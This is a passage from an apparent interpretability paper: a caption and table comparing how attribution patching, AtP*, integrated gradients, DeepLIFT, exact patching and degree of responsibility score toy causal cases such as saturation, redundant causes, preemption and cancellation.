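The DeepLIFT row uses the Rescale rule and the 2016 rule for products. The table gives only the sign of AtP\* scores because the scores depend on the number of layers, and we assume that the backup and m are each in a later layer of a deeper model. AtP\* would also credit the sole saturated cause if the plateau were in an attention softmax. The last row allows us to hold b and m at their clean values.

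| Method | Sole saturated cause | Two redundant causes | Conjunction | Preempted backup | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| AtP\* | 0 | 0, 0 | positive, positive | positive, 0 | positive |
| Second-order correction, many steps | about 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Exact single patching | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
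| DeepLIFT | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
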